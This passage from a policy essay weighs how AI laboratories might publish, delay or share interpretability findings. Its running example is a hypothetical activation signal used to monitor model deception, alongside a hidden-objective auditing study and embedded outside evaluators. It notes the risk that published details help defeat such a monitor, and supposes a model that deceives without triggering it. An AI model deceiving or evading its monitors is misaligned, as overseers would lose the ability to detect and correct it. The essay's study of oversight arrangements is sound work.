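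The essay also says that industry jobs that allow publication attract researchers at salaries roughly 20% lower than similar jobs that forbid it. By that estimate, a company that banned publication would have to pay about 25% more (1 / 0.8 = 1.25). That is a real cost for an ordinary employer, but it may mean little to the richest AI companies, which can pay people to accept secrecy in a way that the Atomic Energy Commission of 1949 could not. One of these companies reportedly offered a single researcher $250 million over four years.

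### The case for keeping findings inside

The companies have more computing power and better models than outsiders, and large teams of specialists. A closed group with these advantages might catch more errors than a larger group of outsiders working on small models. This argument is strong for claims about how a leading model behaves, because only insiders can run the most relevant experiments. It is weaker for claims about methods. Anthropic had the resources to try the random-network test on a large model, but the published demonstration came from four people in Bristol using free models.

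Some findings may also help people build more powerful AI or remove a model's safeguards, which is a good reason to withhold those particular results. The record of cryptography supports this to some extent, since IBM's silence about differential cryptanalysis probably protected American intelligence for a time. But a report that a method does not work is usually less dangerous than the method itself. Nobody can build a better model just from knowing that sparse autoencoders perform worse than linear probes. There are exceptions, such as an exact account of what a safety monitor misses, which would help someone evade it.

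A leading closed group could also stay ahead for a long time. IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret for about sixteen years without any apparent harm to the design of DES. An AI company might develop better interpretability methods than anyone else and gain little from outside criticism. But IBM's designers could check their work by attacking their own cipher, and they had good reason to trust the results. Interpretability researchers could be years ahead and still be wrong about what their methods reveal. A long lead would also be harder to keep than it was in 1974, because AI researchers change employers often and there were very few academic cryptographers then.

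Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2025 that developing very powerful AI in secret would leave too few people checking whether it was aligned, meaning it had the goals its developers intended. His argument concerns keeping whole AI projects secret, which is much more extreme than a company holding back some interpretability papers. A secret project might also hire more safety researchers, and the earlier calculation about reviewers suggests that a few very good ones can replace many ordinary ones, as long as the very good ones do not all share a blind spot.

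The sparse autoencoder case supports Kokotajlo, though more because of who did the checking than because of how many did. Four people in Bristol, six in Moscow and one in London did most of the work to show that the standard scores were unreliable. A secret project could easily hire eleven more people, but its managers would have to know in advance which eleven to choose.

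## Arrangements between full publication and secrecy

A laboratory that publishes a finding does not have to choose critics in advance, because any reader can criticize the finding. But the laboratory also cannot control who reads the paper. For example, a laboratory might find a signal in its model's activations that seems to appear whenever the model is deceiving someone. It might want to use the signal as a monitor, but fear that publishing the details would help others defeat the monitor.

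The laboratory may be wrong about the signal, which might track something that often accompanies deception, such as role-play. It may also be wrong about the danger, because people who can only send text to a closed model cannot read its activations and would have limited use for the details. Someone who can retrain a model could do much more with them, including the laboratory itself, which might accidentally teach its model to deceive without producing the signal.

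### Publishing alignment work by default

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, proposes that governments keep their work on capabilities private and publish their alignment methods, including code, training procedures and evaluations. In one of its examples, the United States has a better method for detecting deceptive outputs. Classifying the method would leave rivals using less safe ones, while publishing it would make everyone less likely to lose control of an AI system, without giving up the US lead in capabilities. The essay argues that agencies are unlikely to publish voluntarily, so the law should require it, with an independent authority deciding what counts as alignment.

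The rule works only if someone can separate the two kinds of research, and the essay acknowledges that they lie on a spectrum. It mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers that people would rate highly. Researchers developed this partly as an alignment technique, but it also helped turn language models into products people wanted to use. For mixed methods, the essay proposes leaving out the details that help capabilities, even though this makes the work somewhat harder to reproduce, and accepting a small capability gain when those details can't be left out.

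The essay places interpretability tools near the alignment end, which seems right for most of today's tools. The claim that alignment methods "only help you not lose control" is harder to accept. A government with a reliable deception detector could trust AI agents with more important work, including military work, and so gain an advantage over rivals. The essay also doesn't address methods that become less effective once people know about them, which is the laboratory's concern in the example.

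Such a laboratory has at least six options between publishing everything at once and telling nobody:

| Option | Closest precedent | Who could check the claim | Who could build on it | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | Wartime patent secrecy orders | Staff, then everyone | Staff, then everyone | Error correction and talent flow, but late |
| Voluntary prepublication review | The NSA's review of cryptography papers | The reviewing body, then everyone, apart from any deletions | Everyone, apart from any deletions | Most of both |
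| Rival internal teams | Los Alamos and Livermore | A second team of staff | The company | Some error correction |
| Outside reviewers with confidential access | JASON and the Skipjack panel | The chosen reviewers | The company | Some error correction |
| Sharing among laboratories | Poland's briefing of British codebreakers in 1939 | Staff at the other laboratories | Those laboratories | Some of both |
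| Publishing the method on an open-weight model | The 1952 rule on isotope separators | Anyone for the method, staff for the private model | Anyone | Both for the method, neither for the private model |

### Waiting, or asking someone else first

With a fixed delay, the laboratory might spend a year testing the signal and building a second monitor that does not depend on it, then publish everything. Google DeepMind's reported six-month embargo on strategic papers is similar, though it is for commercial reasons.

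The patent orders suggest that longer delays reduce follow-on research more, at least for firms without government research contracts. The release date also has to be hard to postpone. GCHQ had set no date for releasing its work on public-key encryption, so the row over *Spycatcher* was enough to delay it. A laboratory could guard against this by leaving a dated copy of its paper with an outside body, with instructions to release it on the set date.

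A delay protects the signal only until someone else finds it. Suppose that outside discoveries happen at random and take one year on average, which is close to the 1970 task force's guess about classified information. The chance that the finding is still secret after *t* years is then

*e*⁻ᵗ

or 61% after six months and 14% after two years. Nobody knows the real rate for deception signals, but outsiders are already looking for them. In 2025 the nonprofit Apollo Research published detectors for Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, they caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in its tests. Apollo's researchers still thought this was not good enough for a robust defence. If one response in a thousand were deceptive, a million responses would produce nearly 10,000 false alarms and at most 1,000 real ones. A laboratory that kept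 a similar detector secret would therefore be hiding something that outsiders partly know about and could help to improve.

Under voluntary prepublication review, the laboratory would send its draft to an outside body, which could recommend publishing, cutting or waiting. The NSA's version interfered little with research, but it dealt with researchers who wanted to publish work that worried the reviewer. In interpretability the laboratory itself is worried, so a reviewer might be most useful for telling it that it has exaggerated the danger, or that its real reasons for withholding work are commercial. The reviewer would need to understand attacks on monitors and have no stake in the company's sales. A government institute could do the job, but no established body seems to do it for interpretability.

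### A second team inside the company

The laboratory could also ask some of its own staff to prove the first team wrong. Anthropic published an experiment of roughly this kind in March 2025. Some of its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four teams who did not know the objective tried to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed.

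The researchers who set this test knew the correct answer, which is usually unavailable in interpretability. A rival team could test the deception signal the same way, using models whose deceptions only that team knew about. But a model trained to deceive for a test may differ internally from one that starts deceiving on its own, and both teams might miss the difference.

The weapons laboratories found that rival review worked best when the teams used different methods, reported privately and had no financial stake in the result. Two teams in one company would find it hard to meet the last condition if they both owned its shares. They would also share managers and probably many assumptions, as Sandia's in-house reviewers seem to have done. An internal rival would not help talent flow either, because students cannot learn from the work and other employers cannot see who did it.

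### Embedded evaluators

Of these arrangements, outside review with confidential access developed fastest in 2026. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding independent evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, who can observe models during training, question staff and report incidents. Six companies then signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that no uniform rules protect evaluators from much more powerful companies.

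In October, Anthropic announced its first team with this level of access in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the team's six members have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question these redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed. Evaluators on a lower tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

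Such a team could examine the evidence for the deception signal, ask for more tests, and tell the public whether it believed the claim. It might also notice if training was weakening the signal. But Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Architecture could matter a great deal in interpretability, because what a signal does depends partly on how the model is built. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other developers, but that it tries to share architecture when the stakes justify it.

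Confidential access has not stopped METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that section using non-public material and judged that the report did not adequately support the claim.

Readers still have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This review began before the embedded programme and is separate from it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found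 most informative, and METR was free to disclose that it had been redacted. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought publishing the details would have given other developers a roadmap for going faster.

His reason is serious, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when additional readers are most valuable. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and that researchers can't develop safety standards from opaque expert judgement. This applies strongly to the deception signal, because interpretability researchers still disagree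 about what would show that an explanation is correct, whereas the Skipjack panel could at least compare a cipher with known attacks.

### Who chooses the evaluators, and who tells them things

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. The invented example with reviewers shows why this matters. Ten insiders left a 72% chance that an error would survive, including a 30% chance that they all shared a blind spot. Now add six outsiders, each with a 20% chance of finding the error. If they do not share the blind spot, survival falls to

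0.3 × 0.8⁶ + 0.7 × 0.95¹⁰ × 0.8⁶ ≈ 19%

If they do share it, survival falls only to about 41%. An honest company can still end up with the second group, because it will naturally trust people who think like its own researchers.

Money could also influence evaluators. Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it, though *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties in an open letter, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models.

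Evaluators also depend on employees to tell them where the problems are. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, its non-public evidence was internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors. Whoever is right, a researcher who doubts a deception signal might now hesitate to tell an evaluator.

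The evaluators also have to keep secrets from one another. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", and its embedded team works apart even from METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic. These precautions are sensible, since METR reported two security incidents in 2026, although it believes that nobody accessed sensitive information. But they also recreate the problem that Quist described in nuclear work. By June 2026 METR had examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (*Progress Report*, 2026). A METR evaluator who had seen a signal fail at one company might not be allowed to warn colleagues who were assessing a similar signal at another.

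### Sharing among laboratories

If the laboratory told its competitors about the signal, they could look for it in their own models. This is the only one of the six options that would immediately let outsiders with full access to the internals test the idea on other leading closed models. Poland's codebreakers similarly shared their work with the British in July 1939, and the British built on it for six years without anyone publishing it.

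A channel for this already exists. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members, as its director Meserole (2026) told Congress, are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All of its member firms at the time signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, and the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information:

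- vulnerabilities, such as ways of bypassing a model's safeguards
- threats, such as people trying to gain unauthorised access to a model
- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

A way of defeating the deception signal would clearly belong in the first category. The signal fits less well, because it is a research finding about how to make a model safer. Members may share such findings anyway. The forum's *Progress Update* says that they have exchanged "enhanced safety protocols" as well as vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this improved their safety and security, though outsiders cannot check the improvement. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing.

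In August 2025 two competitors, Anthropic and OpenAI, published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic found concerning behaviour in two OpenAI models, especially around misuse, and that OpenAI found Claude models weaker on some jailbreak tests. These tests examined what the models did, which is much less commercially sensitive than how they work inside.

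Sharing would still let researchers move between member companies and keep working on the signal. It would exclude universities, Chinese developers and Elon Musk's xAI. It would also give the details to several companies that can retrain powerful models, so it would offer little protection if the laboratory mainly feared that another developer would misuse the details.

### Showing the method on an open-weight model

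The laboratory could instead publish a full demonstration on an open-weight model and withhold what it found in its own models. The 1952 American rule similarly let outside engineers assess a single isotope-separating unit but not how the production plant used it.

In June 2024 OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 and published the method, the code and examples of the features. It released trained autoencoders for its older open-weight model GPT-2, but not the one for GPT-4. The following month Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. In May 2025 Anthropic released tools for tracing circuits in open-weight models. Outsiders have used such releases to build on the companies' methods and to criticize them, and newcomers can learn the field from the releases.

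People without much computing power are also gaining better access to the internals of large models. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led from Northeastern University with American government funding, lets researchers run experiments remotely on the activations of large open-weight models. A company could offer a similar service for a closed model, so that approved researchers could measure its activations without downloading its parameters. The researchers might still infer things the company wanted to hide, so it would have to limit the experiments they could run.

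An open-weight demonstration would let anyone check whether the deception signal was really tracking role-play, and publish a better version. It would not show how well the signal worked in the private model. The replications of Anthropic's emotion study had the same limitation.

This option also has a trade-off. If the two models are similar enough for outsiders' results to apply to the private one, those results may also help someone defeat its monitor, but if the models are too different, the demonstration provides little evidence about whether the monitor works. The laboratory could reduce the problem by asking embedded evaluators to run the published procedure on the private model and report how often it failed, without saying on which examples.
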